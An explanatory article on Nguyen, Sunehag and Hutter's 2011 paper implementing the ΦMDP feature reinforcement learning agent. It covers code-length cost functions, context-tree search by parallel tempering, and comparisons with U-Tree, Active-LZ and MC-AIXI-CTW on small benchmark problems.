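# "Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice" (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011): the first implementation of the ΦMDP framework

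## What problem did the ΦMDP framework set out to solve?

*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011) is a paper by Phuong Nguyen, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists at the Australian National University. It describes a program that learns to act by trial and error and works out for itself which parts of its past are worth remembering. Hutter had set out the general scheme in 2008 and 2009 under the name feature Markov decision process, or ΦMDP (Φ is the Greek letter phi), but had not run it on any task. The three authors call their experiments the first empirical evaluation of ΦMDP. They posted a preprint in August 2011, and the paper was scheduled for the afternoon of 9 September at the ninth European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Athens, according to the programme on the workshop's *EWRL9 (2011)* page. Hutter was the workshop's general chair.

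### Rewards, states and memory

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that act in an environment and learn from rewards. At time t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ, then chooses an action aₜ, and the environment produces the next observation and reward. The history hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ … oₜrₜ is the complete record of this exchange up to the choice of aₜ. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, without initially knowing how the environment works.

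One version of the problem is well understood: the finite Markov decision process (MDP). Here the agent always sees which of a limited number of states it is in, and the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. A chess position against an opponent of fixed habits is roughly a state in this sense, because it makes no difference how the pieces got there. Since an action may pay off only much later, Nguyen and colleagues measure success by the usual discounted return,

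Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

Q-learning is a simple way to find good actions in an MDP whose probabilities are unknown. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Whenever action a in state s leads to reward r and a new state s′, the agent corrects one entry:

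Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that gap the update closes. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 1, the highest entry in the new state is 8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The gap is 1 + 7.2 − 5 = 3.2, so the entry moves to 5.32. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates shrink in a suitable way, the table converges to the true values.

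All of this assumes that the agent can tell which state it is in. Often it cannot, because different situations look the same, a problem called perceptual aliasing. Suppose a robot meets identical-looking junctions in two corridors, with its charger to the left in one and to the right in the other. A Q-table indexed by the camera image has a single entry for "turn left at the junction". Updates from the two junctions push its value in opposite directions, so it fluctuates around an average that is wrong for both. The robot could solve this problem by remembering which corridor it had entered. Raw observations can also contain too much detail. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so a table with a row for each image would almost never use the same row twice.

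An established remedy is to model the world as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only incomplete information about the state of an underlying MDP. But learning such a model from experience is an unsolved problem, and exact planning is undecidable in general even when the model is known, as Mahmud (2010) points out in *Constructing States for Reinforcement Learning*. In practice, a human designer usually decides what should count as a state for each task. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, called this an art that takes designers considerable effort, and made automating it the goal of ΦMDP.

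### AIXI, the ideal behind it

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that needs no designer and no states. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) introduces AIXI, which combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction with decision theory. AIXI treats every computer program that could be generating its inputs as a hypothesis. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and AIXI discards programs whose output contradicts the history. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture of the remaining programs. The only assumption is that some computable process produces the world.

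No computer can run this agent. Its exact weights cannot be computed, because some programs never finish and no procedure can identify all of them in advance. Hutter described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable" and proposed a bounded variant, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each a time t. Its running time is of the order t·2ˡ, so a limit of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10³⁰. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI as originally defined, with an infinite horizon, does not meet even the asymptotic standard: no program can give provisional answers that are sure to settle eventually on AIXI's choice. One reason is that when two actions have exactly equal value, the tie is hard to detect, and an approximation may switch between them forever. The other is that the original formula for future value conditions on surviving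 forever. By accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best and defining future value recursively, Leike and Hutter obtained an agent that can be approached in the limit, but still without a usable running time.

ΦMDP keeps AIXI's setting but gives up most of its generality. Hutter's first short account, *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), says that ΦMDP "could be regarded as a scaled-down practical instantiation of AIXI"; the longer 2009 paper says that it is one. In both, the agent starts from bare histories in an unknown environment and prefers explanations with short descriptions. But AIXI averages over all explanations, while ΦMDP commits to one. AIXI also predicts everything it will observe, whereas ΦMDP models only what bears on reward, which is why Hutter expected it to need less computation. The connection is loose, and Hutter did not derive ΦMDP from AIXI or bound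 how much reward the simplification might lose. His later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes feature reinforcement learning as "more practical but less general work" and mentions it separately from direct approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010).

### Scoring a map by code length

The 2009 paper centers on a feature map Φ, a function that maps any history to one of a limited number of states, sₜ = Φ(hₜ). Histories that the agent doesn't need to distinguish map to the same state. Hutter gave several examples. In chess against a fixed opponent, Φ can return the current board. For moving bodies in classical physics, it can return the last two observed positions, which are enough to calculate velocity. In a clinical trial with unknown success rates, the running counts of outcomes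 are enough. If Φ returns the entire history, it loses no information, but no state ever recurs, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

Choosing among maps requires a standard of relevance, and the similarity of observations isn't enough to provide one. Hutter gives the example of tiny differences between images, which are irrelevant when driving a car but decisive when buying a painting, because they distinguish an original from a copy. ΦMDP uses rewards to determine what is relevant. A good map produces states that behave like the states of an MDP and make the rewards predictable, and Hutter measured both properties in bits.

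The measure rests on a standard result about compression. Take a sequence of n symbols drawn independently from an alphabet of m, with unknown frequencies. Its code length is

CL = nH + ((m − 1)/2) log n

where log is the base-2 logarithm and H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol that an ideal code needs. The second term pays for writing down the frequencies themselves. A sample of n symbols pins down a frequency only to an accuracy of about 1/√n, so ½ log n bits each are enough, and the last frequency follows from the others. A thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 900 times have H ≈ 0.469 and cost about 469 + 5 = 474 bits. A thousand tosses with equal heads and tails cost 1005.

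An MDP breaks up into many such sequences. Fix a state and an action, and list the states that followed each time the agent took that action there; in a true MDP these successors are independent draws from one distribution, so the formula applies. Adding up over all pairs of state and action gives the code length of the whole state sequence. The rewards work the same way, with one list for each combination of state, action and next state. The cost of a map on a history is then

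Cost(Φ) = CL(states given actions) + CL(rewards given states and actions) + CL(Φ)

and the agent should use the map with the lowest cost. The last term, absent from the 2008 version, is a penalty for the complexity of the map itself; it separates maps that agree on the history so far, and Hutter allowed dropping it when all the candidates are simple. Actions cost nothing because the agent chose them. Observations cost nothing either, since they matter only through the states, and this is what lets the method ignore a camera's irrelevant detail.

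Each of the first two terms penalizes a different error. With a single state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but the reward code is long because any pattern in the rewards that depends on the situation is lost. With very many states, the rewards may become easy to predict, but the state code grows because it must include each state's transition frequencies, which are estimated from few visits. The map with the lowest total should keep what helps to predict reward and drop the rest.

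### A tiny example

Hutter worked through a case small enough to check by hand. Observations are tosses of a fair coin, 0 or 1. There is only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one: 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate maps remember the last k observations. Evidently k = 2 is right, and the question is whether the cost agrees. (In this example Hutter lets the reward depend on the current state alone and sets the penalty for Φ to zero.)

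With no memory there is one state, and the rewards look like independent draws from four equally common values. Coding them takes 2 bits per step, plus 1.5 log n for the three free frequencies. With one observation remembered, each state leaves only two possible rewards, so the reward code falls to about 1 bit per step. But the states are now coin tosses that take another bit per step, which brings the total back to about 2 bits. With two observations remembered, the state determines the reward, so the rewards need no bits beyond those for their frequency tables. The states still take only 1 bit per step, because each of the four states has just two possible successors.

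| Observations remembered | States | Cost in bits after n steps | n = 16 | n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2n + 1.5 log n | 38 | 2015 |
| 1 | 2 | 2n + 4 log(n/2) | 44 | 2036 |
| 2 | 4 | n + 12 log(n/4) | 40 | 1096 |
| 3 | 8 | n + 40 log(n/8) | 56 | 1279 |

After a thousand steps, the correct map has the shortest code by a wide margin. Remembering a third observation doesn't improve the predictions and adds about 180 bits for the extra frequencies. With five observations (32 states), the code would be about 3700 bits long, far longer than with no memory at all. After 16 steps, however, the map with no memory has the shortest code, at 38 bits against 40, and the correct map takes the lead only at about 25 steps. The criterion can therefore select a map that is too small when data are scarce, even in a problem this simple, and larger problems have many more frequencies to encode.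 The one-observation map predicts rewards better than the map with no memory, but its code is longer after both 16 and 1000 steps, so a partly correct map may have no advantage under the criterion. Hutter expected some approximate map to be selected in more realistic cases.

Hutter also thought the Cost criterion probably penalises large state spaces too heavily, because it counts the code length of the states as well as the rewards. Only the rewards matter in the end, and the states are the agent's own construction. He therefore derived an alternative, ICost, which sums over all possible state sequences and so counts only the code length of the rewards and the model's parameters.

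### What theory had settled by 2011

The 2009 paper also gives a design for a complete agent. The agent starts with one state and proposes random changes, either splitting a state in two or merging several. It keeps changes that lower the cost and occasionally one that raises it. It estimates the MDP's probabilities by counting, then solves the MDP to find the best action. To encourage the agent to try actions it has seldom taken, the design adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which the agent never reaches.

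*Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Hutter and Sunehag, 2010) examines whether minimising the cost leads to the right map in the long run. Its main theorem covers prediction without actions. It assumes a finite list of candidate maps, each a finite-state machine with bounded memory, meaning that some fixed number of recent observations always determines its state. A machine of the same kind must have generated the data, and it must be ergodic, meaning that it can get from any of its states to any other. If the list contains a map that yields the optimal model, then with probability one there is a finite time N after which the lowest-cost map is always one whose estimated model converges to that optimum. This is because, as in the tiny example, a map that predicts worse needs a fixed number of extra bits per step, so its disadvantage grows in proportion to n. The penalty for extra parameters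 grows more slowly, typically like log n, so the difference in prediction eventually outweighs it.

The theorem gives no value for N, and it assumes that the agent can find the map on the list that minimises the cost function. For an agent that acts, Hutter and Sunehag proved a similar result using ICost, with the added condition that the frequency of each action in each state of the environment's generating machine converges. This condition is restrictive because a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour, and they left open how to choose actions that would make the result useful for reinforcement learning. Ergodicity is also a strong assumption. It rules out mistakes that the agent can never undo, and Hutter had begun his 2009 argument for ΦMDP by remarking that reality is not ergodic.

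Before 2011, Mahmud, also at the Australian National University, had tested an agent that maps histories to the states of a learned finite-state machine. Hutter and Sunehag credited that work with the first empirical results for the framework. But Mahmud selected machines by a Bayesian criterion, the probability they give to the observed rewards, rather than by Hutter's code-length cost. The 2011 paper's claim to be first therefore holds for ΦMDP with that cost, but less clearly for the wider idea of learning a map from histories to states.

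Hutter's 2009 paper left open whether ICost is the right criterion and how to generate and search for good maps. A working agent needed an answer to the second question. A cost function can rank proposed maps, but the number of possible maps is enormous, and Hutter called his own split-and-merge routine "simplistic". Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter worked on the search problem and also adjusted the weights in the cost so that the agent could find the right map from less data.

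## How does the 2011 agent find its states and learn to act?

Nguyen and colleagues named their agent GSΦA, for Generic Stochastic ΦMDP Agent. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning: State of the Art*, call the same agent CTΦMDP, after the context trees that serve as its feature maps. In the experiments it went through five steps:

1. Take 5,000 random actions and record the history.
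2. Search for a feature map with a low cost on that history.
3. Translate the history into the map's states, and estimate the transition probabilities and expected rewards of the resulting MDP by counting.
4. Compute the value of every action in every state from these estimates.
5. Act on those values, and correct them by Q-learning after each further step.

Step 2 is the hard part. Once the agent has a map, the rest is mostly standard. For each pair of state and action, it estimates the expected reward as

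(R_max + r₁ + … + r_m) / (m + 1)

where r₁ to r_m are the rewards it has received for that action in that state, and R_max is the highest possible reward. This is an ordinary average with one imaginary best-case sample added. If the highest reward is 10 and an action has paid −1 on three occasions, the estimate is 1.75. After 99 such payments it is −0.89. An action that the agent has seldom tried therefore looks better than its record, which gives the agent a reason to try it again. Hutter's 2009 design used an imaginary high-reward state for the same purpose.

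The agent then fills in its Q-table by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

to every entry, where T and R are the estimated probabilities and rewards. This takes no new experience, because the update averages over all the successors in the estimated model, whereas Q-learning uses only the one that actually followed. The agent switches to Q-learning afterwards because one small correction per step is much cheaper than re-estimating the model and repeating the iteration. The discount factor is 0.999999, so a reward a million steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value. The learning rate stays at 0.01. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires rates that shrink, but Nguyen and colleagues remark that a small constant is often adequate in practice. Their published settings include no rate of random exploration,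 so after the first 5,000 steps only the optimistic estimates encourage the agent to try neglected actions.

The agent can add the new experience to the old history and go back to step 2, this time without the random actions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this when random actions don't reveal enough to identify a good map, but they ran the loop only once in their experiments. The agent therefore chose its states using only the history from its random actions, and later experience could change only the Q-values.

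### Two weights in the cost

The search minimises a modified version of Hutter's cost:

Cost(Φ) = α CL_β(states given actions) + (1 − α) CL_β(rewards given states and actions)

CL_β = nH + β ((m − 1)/2) log n

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between predicting states and predicting rewards, and the weight β scales the penalty for parameters. The formula omits the separate penalty for the complexity of the map. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, it gives half the original cost and ranks maps in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues set both weights to 0.1, so a bit of reward code counts nine times as much as a bit of state code, and the penalty for each parameter is a tenth of what it was.

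They did this because data are limited, and under the original weights a good map with many parameters may need a very long history to overcome the penalty for those parameters.

Hutter's coin-toss example shows the effect of changing the weights. The reward depends on the last two observations, yet after 16 steps the original criterion selects the map with no memory. For the two-observation map, the state code has 16 bits of data and 12 bits of parameters, and the reward code has only 12 bits of parameters. The original weights give this map a total of 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 12 = 20, against 19 for the map with no memory, and the criterion selects the lower total. The new weights also multiply the parameter bits by 0.1. The totals become 0.1 × 17.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.8 for the two-observation map and 29.3 for the map with no memory, so the new criterion selects the two-observation map.

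| Observations remembered | α = 0.5, β = 1 | α = 0.1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 29.34 |
| 1 | 22 | 16.84 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 28 | 2.96 |

In this case, either change alone would have given the right map the lowest cost, but the change to α also makes that map easier to find. Under the original weights, a map that uses one observation has a higher cost than a map that uses none, so a search that adds one observation at a time must first accept a worse map. Reducing β alone still leaves a small rise in cost, from 16.3 to 16.6. With α at 0.1, the cost falls at both steps.

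A small β weakens protection against overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as patterns. In the table, the right map's margin over the needlessly large three-observation map shrinks from 8 to 0.16. More generally, fitting one extra frequency to pure noise shortens a code by about 0.72 bits on average. With β = 1, the penalty for a frequency estimated from 5,000 samples is 6.1 bits, which easily outweighs that gain. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.61 bits, too little to outweigh it, and it is even smaller for frequencies estimated from fewer samples. Some protection remains because the formula also penalizes transitions and rewards that never occur. Nguyen and colleagues defend a small β as common statistical practice and cite the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, which corresponds to β = 2/log n. For 5,000 samples that is about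 0.23 (using natural logarithms), more than twice their own setting. An overgrown tree also slows learning because it spreads the same experience over more states.

They also assert that the two weights can be ignored once the history is very long. This is true of β, which affects only the log n term, but not in general of α, which multiplies the parts that grow in proportion to n. If one imperfect map predicts rewards better and another predicts its own states better, α can determine which has the lower cost, however long the history. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter warn that, under the original cost, the need to predict details with no bearing on value can lead to maps much larger than necessary. A low α eases this problem by giving such details less weight, but they still count.

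### Context trees as feature maps

The agent searches among action-observation context trees. To find its current state, it starts at the root and works backwards through the history. It follows the branch for the latest observation, then the branch for the action before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which is the state. Past rewards don't affect which branch it follows. Branches can differ in length, so the agent can use a long stretch of history where that helps to predict rewards and a short one elsewhere.

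GSΦA considers only Markov trees, in which the current state, the next action and the next observation always determine the next state. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this property with trees that use only observations, each 0 or 1. In the tree with leaves 00, 01, 10 and 11, written with the oldest observation first, state 01 followed by observation 1 always leads to state 11, and the other transitions are also fully determined. The tree with leaves 0, 001, 101 and 11 is not Markov. If the state is 0 and the next observation is 1, the next state could be 001 or 101, because the state 0 doesn't include the observation before the 0. Splitting the leaf 0 into 00 and 10 makes the tree Markov.

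The Markov property of a tree guarantees only that the agent can update its state from one step to the next. The states may not form a true MDP, because the probability of the next observation or reward may still depend on events further back than the leaf extends. The agent has to detect this dependence through the cost function, which assigns long codes to states that predict poorly.

The number of trees rules out trying them all. Let K(d) be the number of action-observation context trees of depth at most d, Markov or not. Then

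K(d + 2) = (K(d)^|A| + 1)^|O| + 1, with K(0) = 1 and K(1) = 2,

where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. The final 1 counts the tree that is only a root. Otherwise the root has |O| branches, and each branch either stops or divides into |A| smaller trees of depth at most d. With three actions and three observations, there are (1 + 1)³ + 1 = 9 trees up to depth 2. Up to depth 4 there are (9³ + 1)³ + 1 = 389,017,001, and up to depth 6 about 2 × 10⁷⁷. Depth 4 covers only the last two observations and the two actions before them. The restriction to Markov trees reduces these numbers, and Nguyen and colleagues call the reduction significant without giving a count.

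### Parallel tempering

The agent therefore searches at random. It makes a small change to its current tree and accepts the new tree with probability

min{1, C · e^(−Δ/T)}

where Δ is the increase in cost, T is a positive number called the temperature, and C is a correction factor for unequal proposal probabilities. If C is 1, the agent always accepts a cheaper tree and sometimes accepts a more expensive one, which allows it to leave a tree that is merely better than its neighbours. A high temperature makes such moves common. Simulated annealing, the best-known search of this kind, starts hot and cools down gradually, but the right cooling schedule varies from problem to problem and is usually unknown.

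Parallel tempering needs no cooling schedule because it runs several copies of the search, each at its own fixed temperature. GSΦA uses ten, with Tᵢ = β · i · log n for i from 1 to 10. After 5,000 steps of history, the temperatures range from about 1.2 to 12.3. With C = 1, a change that raises the cost by 5 has a 2% chance of acceptance in the coldest copy and a 67% chance in the hottest, so the hotter copies search more widely while the colder ones refine their current solutions.

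Neighbouring copies occasionally exchange trees. If copy a is colder than copy b, the probability of accepting an exchange is

min{1, e^((1/Tₐ − 1/T_b)(Costₐ − Cost_b))}

so the exchange always goes ahead when the hotter copy holds the cheaper tree. A promising tree found at a high temperature can in this way pass down to a copy that will improve it in small steps. Exchanges in the other direction happen less often. If the colder copy's tree is cheaper by β log n, the chosen temperatures give an acceptance probability of 61% between the two coldest copies and 99% between the two hottest.

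The search runs for 100 iterations. In the pseudocode, every copy considers one new tree per iteration, and then the program attempts one exchange with probability 0.3. In the paper's prose, the exchange replaces the updates. Either way, the agent examines at most about 1,000 proposed trees and returns the one with the lowest objective value that any copy has held. With so few attempts, success depends heavily on which trees the agent proposes.

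### Proposing the next tree

Hutter had suggested random splits and merges. On a context tree, splitting a leaf extends the history that its state covers by one symbol, and merging sibling leaves shortens it by one symbol. Nguyen and colleagues kept these two moves but had to add repairs, because a single split or merge can destroy the Markov property.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent splits the leaf 00101, whose symbols are alternately observations and actions. The new states also include the action that came before these five symbols. The last two symbols, 01, arrive with the latest step. Just before that step the history ended in 001, so the state at that point must already include the earlier action, or the agent cannot determine which new state it has entered. The agent therefore splits 001 as well, and splits 0 for the same reason. It continues until the tree is Markov again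 and treats the whole chain of splits as one move. Merging works the same way. After one merge, the agent also merges any other nodes whose extra detail it can no longer track.

For each proposal, the agent lists the nodes it may split and the nodes it may merge, including a node only if all the repairs are allowed too. If both lists contain nodes, it picks each list with probability ½, then picks a node from the chosen list uniformly at random. If one list is empty, it uses the other.

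Nguyen and colleagues added restrictions that steer the search. The agent may not split a leaf whose state never occurs in the history, because no data would justify the split. It may do so later if the state appears in a longer history. When a split lowers the cost, the agent locks it and never merges that node again. It also copies the new states into the trees at the other nine temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues call the specialised proposal rule critically important, but they report no tests with the locking or the sharing switched off, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes.

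### Correcting for unequal proposals

A random search with unequal proposal probabilities favours some trees only because it proposes them more often. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, the standard method for such searches, corrects for this. *The Metropolitan-Hastings Algorithm and Extensions* (Sawyer, 2010) gives the correction factor as the probability of proposing the return move divided by the probability of proposing the move itself.

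Suppose that the current tree has N_S nodes the agent may split, and that the tree after the split has N′_M nodes it may merge. If both kinds of move are available in both trees, the agent proposes this particular split with probability 1/(2N_S) and the return merge with probability 1/(2N′_M). The factor for the split is therefore

C = [1/(2N′_M)] / [1/(2N_S)] = N_S / N′_M

For a split, Nguyen and colleagues print N′_M / N_S, the inverse of the derived ratio, and their formula for a merge is also inverted. Other work on trees supports the derivation. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) describes a sampler that also chooses between growing and shrinking a tree with equal probability. Its factor for growth is the number of splittable leaves in the old tree over the number of mergeable nodes in the new one. *SBAMDT* (2025), a paper on regression with decision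 trees, puts the counts in the same order.

The inversion may be only a misprint. The paper defines the correction factor correctly in words and symbols before giving the inverted counts, but its pseudocode also swaps the two proposal probabilities, so the text doesn't show what the program computed. If the program used the inverse, trees would usually have been less likely to grow, because a tree tends to have more leaves to split than nodes ready to merge. With N_S = 20 and N′_M = 5, the correct factor is 4 and the printed one is ¼. This sixteenfold difference is equivalent to adding 3.4 to the new tree's cost in the coldest copy, or 34 in the hottest. In the coin-toss example, remembering the second observation lowers the cost by about 4,500 after 5,000 steps, so the error would hardly matter there. It could matter for splits that lower the cost only slightly.

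Even the corrected ratio doesn't cover every case. If the tree is only a root, the agent can only split it, so the ½ drops out of the forward probability and the factor is half as large. Kontoyiannis and colleagues adjust for such cases, but Nguyen and colleagues do not. Some merges also can't be undone in one move. In another of the 2011 paper's examples, merging the node 0 forces merges at 001, 021 and 00101. Splitting 00101 again would restore 001 and 0 but not 021, and splitting 021 would restore only 0 with it. The probability of proposing the return move is then zero, so the standard rule would always reject the merge.

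Locking departs from the standard method more seriously. Metropolis–Hastings relies on detailed balance, which requires that in the long run the search moves from any tree x to any tree y as often as from y to x. A locked split breaks this condition because it allows movement in only one direction. Copying states between temperatures also changes trees without an acceptance test. GSΦA's search is therefore a heuristic, and the usual guarantees for such samplers don't apply.

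The agent needs only one good tree rather than exact samples, and locking keeps it from using its 1,000 proposals to undo useful splits. But a split that lowers the cost early on can become redundant once the tree has grown elsewhere. A split can also lower the cost by chance, which a β of 0.1 makes more likely. The agent cannot remove either kind of split, and sharing may spread it to the other nine copies. Nguyen's later thesis, *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, replaced the random search with one that computes the optimal context tree exactly.

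## How did it compare with the other agents?

Nguyen and colleagues compared GSΦA with U-Tree, Active-LZ and MC-AIXI-CTW, three agents that also use trees of recent history to cope with perceptual aliasing. On four small problems, GSΦA did better than Active-LZ every time, learned faster or better than U-Tree on three, and roughly matched MC-AIXI-CTW with far less computation.

### The three rivals

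U-Tree, the oldest of these agents, is described in McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996). It starts with a single state and grows a tree while it acts. Each leaf is a state with its own Q-values. Below each leaf, U-Tree keeps a "fringe" of trial branches and sorts its stored experiences among them. It compares the future rewards recorded in those branches with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap is too large to be chance, the trial branches become real leaves. U-Tree can also split on one feature of an observation and ignore the rest. On a simulated highway with over 2,500 possible sensor readings, it needed only 143 states and drove better than a program an expert had written in two hours.

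Each of these tests applies to one leaf, whereas the ΦMDP cost function scores a whole map. If the reward depends on whether two past coin tosses match, neither toss alone predicts it, so a fringe one level deep shows no difference and U-Tree doesn't split. A deeper fringe would reveal the pattern but would require many more trial branches. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, warn that U-Tree can settle early on a poor set of states and never recover.

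*Universal Reinforcement Learning* (Farias, Moallemi and colleagues, 2010) describes Active-LZ, an agent based on Lempel–Ziv compression. This method cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest stretch that is not already a phrase. For example, it cuts 001011 into 0, 01 and 011. Active-LZ cuts up its sequence of observations and actions in the same way and uses the unfinished phrase as the context. For each context, it counts which observations followed each action and estimates the long-run cost of acting there. Farias and colleagues proved that the agent's average cost converges to the best possible whenever the future depends only on some fixed number of recent observations and actions, even if the agent doesn't know that number.

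However, Active-LZ can converge very slowly. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, it was still below the optimum after 100 million steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, while MC-AIXI-CTW reached the optimum within a million. Active-LZ keeps separate statistics for every context it encounters, even when contexts differ only in irrelevant details. Its context also resets at the start of each phrase, so it can lose information from one step earlier.

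MC-AIXI-CTW writes observations and rewards as bits and predicts them one at a time from the bits before. In a single tree, a leaf that has seen a zeros and b ones gives the next bit a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) of being a one. The agent doesn't choose a tree. It averages over all trees up to a set depth D, giving larger trees less weight. Context tree weighting, the CTW in the name, makes this affordable by calculating one number for each node:

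P(node) = ½ P(bits seen here, without a split) + ½ P(left child) P(right child)

The two halves stand for trees that stop at the node and trees that continue below it. Each new bit affects only the nodes on one path, so about D small updates replace a sum over a doubly exponential number of trees.

To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. It tries promising actions more often, averages the simulated rewards, and picks the action with the highest average. It repeats this procedure at every step, whereas GSΦA only looks up the largest entry in its Q-table.

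### Four small problems

At chosen points in training, Nguyen and colleagues stopped all learning and switched off the other agents' exploration. They then measured each agent's average reward over 5,000 actions and averaged the results of ten runs. They used the same GSΦA settings for every problem and did not fine-tune them. They plotted the scores but gave no table, and described the outcomes as follows.

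| Problem | States found by GSΦA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Grid | 34 | GSΦA optimal after its 5,000 random actions; MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree also found the optimum; Active-LZ had not after 50,000 steps |
| Tiger | 39 | GSΦA earned a positive average after 5,000 steps and equalled MC-AIXI-CTW from 10,000; U-Tree became positive only after 50,000; Active-LZ did far worse |
| Cheese Maze | 43 | GSΦA marginally behind MC-AIXI-CTW after 5,000 steps and level from 10,000; U-Tree and Active-LZ stayed behind |
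| Kuhn Poker | 89 | GSΦA comparable to MC-AIXI-CTW; U-Tree and Active-LZ lost money |

In the 4×4 Grid, the agent moves around a board of 16 cells and always sees the same observation. It earns 1 for entering the bottom-right corner and then lands at random on one of the other 15 cells. The best policy is to alternate between right and down, since pushing against a wall does no harm. This takes 62/15 ≈ 4.13 steps on average, or 0.242 reward per step, which agrees with the 0.24 that Veness and colleagues measured for MC-AIXI-CTW. To follow this policy, the agent needs to remember only its last action. GSΦA used 34 states, probably because its cost function favours predicting rewards. The chance of reaching the corner depends on how often the agent has recently moved right and down, so a longer memory improves the prediction even when it doesn't change the best action.

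The Cheese Maze has eleven cells. Five form a corridor along the top, and three dead-end passages, each two cells long, lead down from it. A mouse starts in a random cell and sees only which of the four sides are walls. The reward is −1 for a move, −10 for hitting a wall and +10 for finding the cheese. The upper cells of the three passages look identical, as do the three dead ends. Two of the corridor cells also look the same as each other. GSΦA's tree branches first on the current observation. For the passage and corridor cells, it then branches on the last action and, in some cases, the previous observation. A mouse that has just moved down from the top-left corner knows that it is in the left passage. If it has come up from a dead end, it can't tell which passage it is in, because the dead ends look alike. Every bump into a wall also pushes the last informative observation one step further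 back, so no tree of limited depth can cover every case.

Kuhn Poker uses a deck of one jack, one queen and one king. Each player stakes a chip and receives a card, and the first player either bets another chip or passes. The agent always plays second and has the same choice. If the first player passes and the agent bets, the first player chooses again. A player who passes after the other has bet loses the pot; otherwise the higher card wins it. The opponent follows a fixed Nash strategy, which no reply can exploit, so the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average.

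89 states is a surprisingly large number for this game. The agent acts once per round, and Veness and colleagues count six possible observations, which fits three cards times the opponent's two opening moves. If each observation gives both the card and the move, the agent needs only six states, because the deals are independent and the opponent never adapts. Most of GSΦA's states would then reflect chance events in past rounds, a kind of overfitting that its low parameter penalty allows. GSΦA still played about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW. But Veness and colleagues needed five million steps to bring MC-AIXI-CTW close to the optimum, so matching it earlier in training doesn't show that GSΦA played near-optimally.

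### When to open the door in Tiger

In Tiger, gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. After the agent opens a door, the gold and the tiger are placed at random again.

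After one report, opening a door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If two reports agree, the probability that they are right is

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.970

and opening is worth about +6.7. If they disagree, they cancel out and the agent is back at even odds. A third report then gives a majority of two to one, but the odds are exactly the same as after a single report. Opening is again worth −6.5, and the agent should keep listening.

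Nguyen and colleagues describe a different policy as optimal, and say that GSΦA, MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree all reached it. Under this policy, the agent listens twice and opens a door if the reports agree. Otherwise it listens once more and follows the majority. The reports agree 74.5% of the time, so an episode averages 3.255 steps and a reward of 1.06, or 0.33 per step. Waiting until one side leads by two reports takes more steps but earns more than three times as much per step.

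| Policy | Right door | Steps per episode | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open after one report | 85% | 2 | −3.75 |
| Two agreeing reports, otherwise the majority of three | 93.9% | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| Open when one side leads by two | 97.0% | 3.68 | 1.08 |
| Open when one side leads by three | 99.5% | 5.24 | 0.98 |

A lead of two is therefore the best rule, and the earlier experiments support the calculation. Veness and colleagues measured an average of 1.12 per step for MC-AIXI-CTW on Tiger. Chance could easily explain the difference from the 1.08 expected under this rule, since a 5,000-step average has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A score of 1.12 would be very unlikely under the majority rule.

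The 2011 paper may describe the learned policies loosely, and the agents may really have waited for a lead of two. A plot might not show the difference. The Tiger graph in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* runs from −30 to 5, and the gap between the two policies is about 2% of that height. MC-AIXI-CTW may also have played worse in 2011 than in 2010. Its 2010 score of 1.12 required 25,000 simulations per step, and Nguyen and colleagues do not state how many they used.

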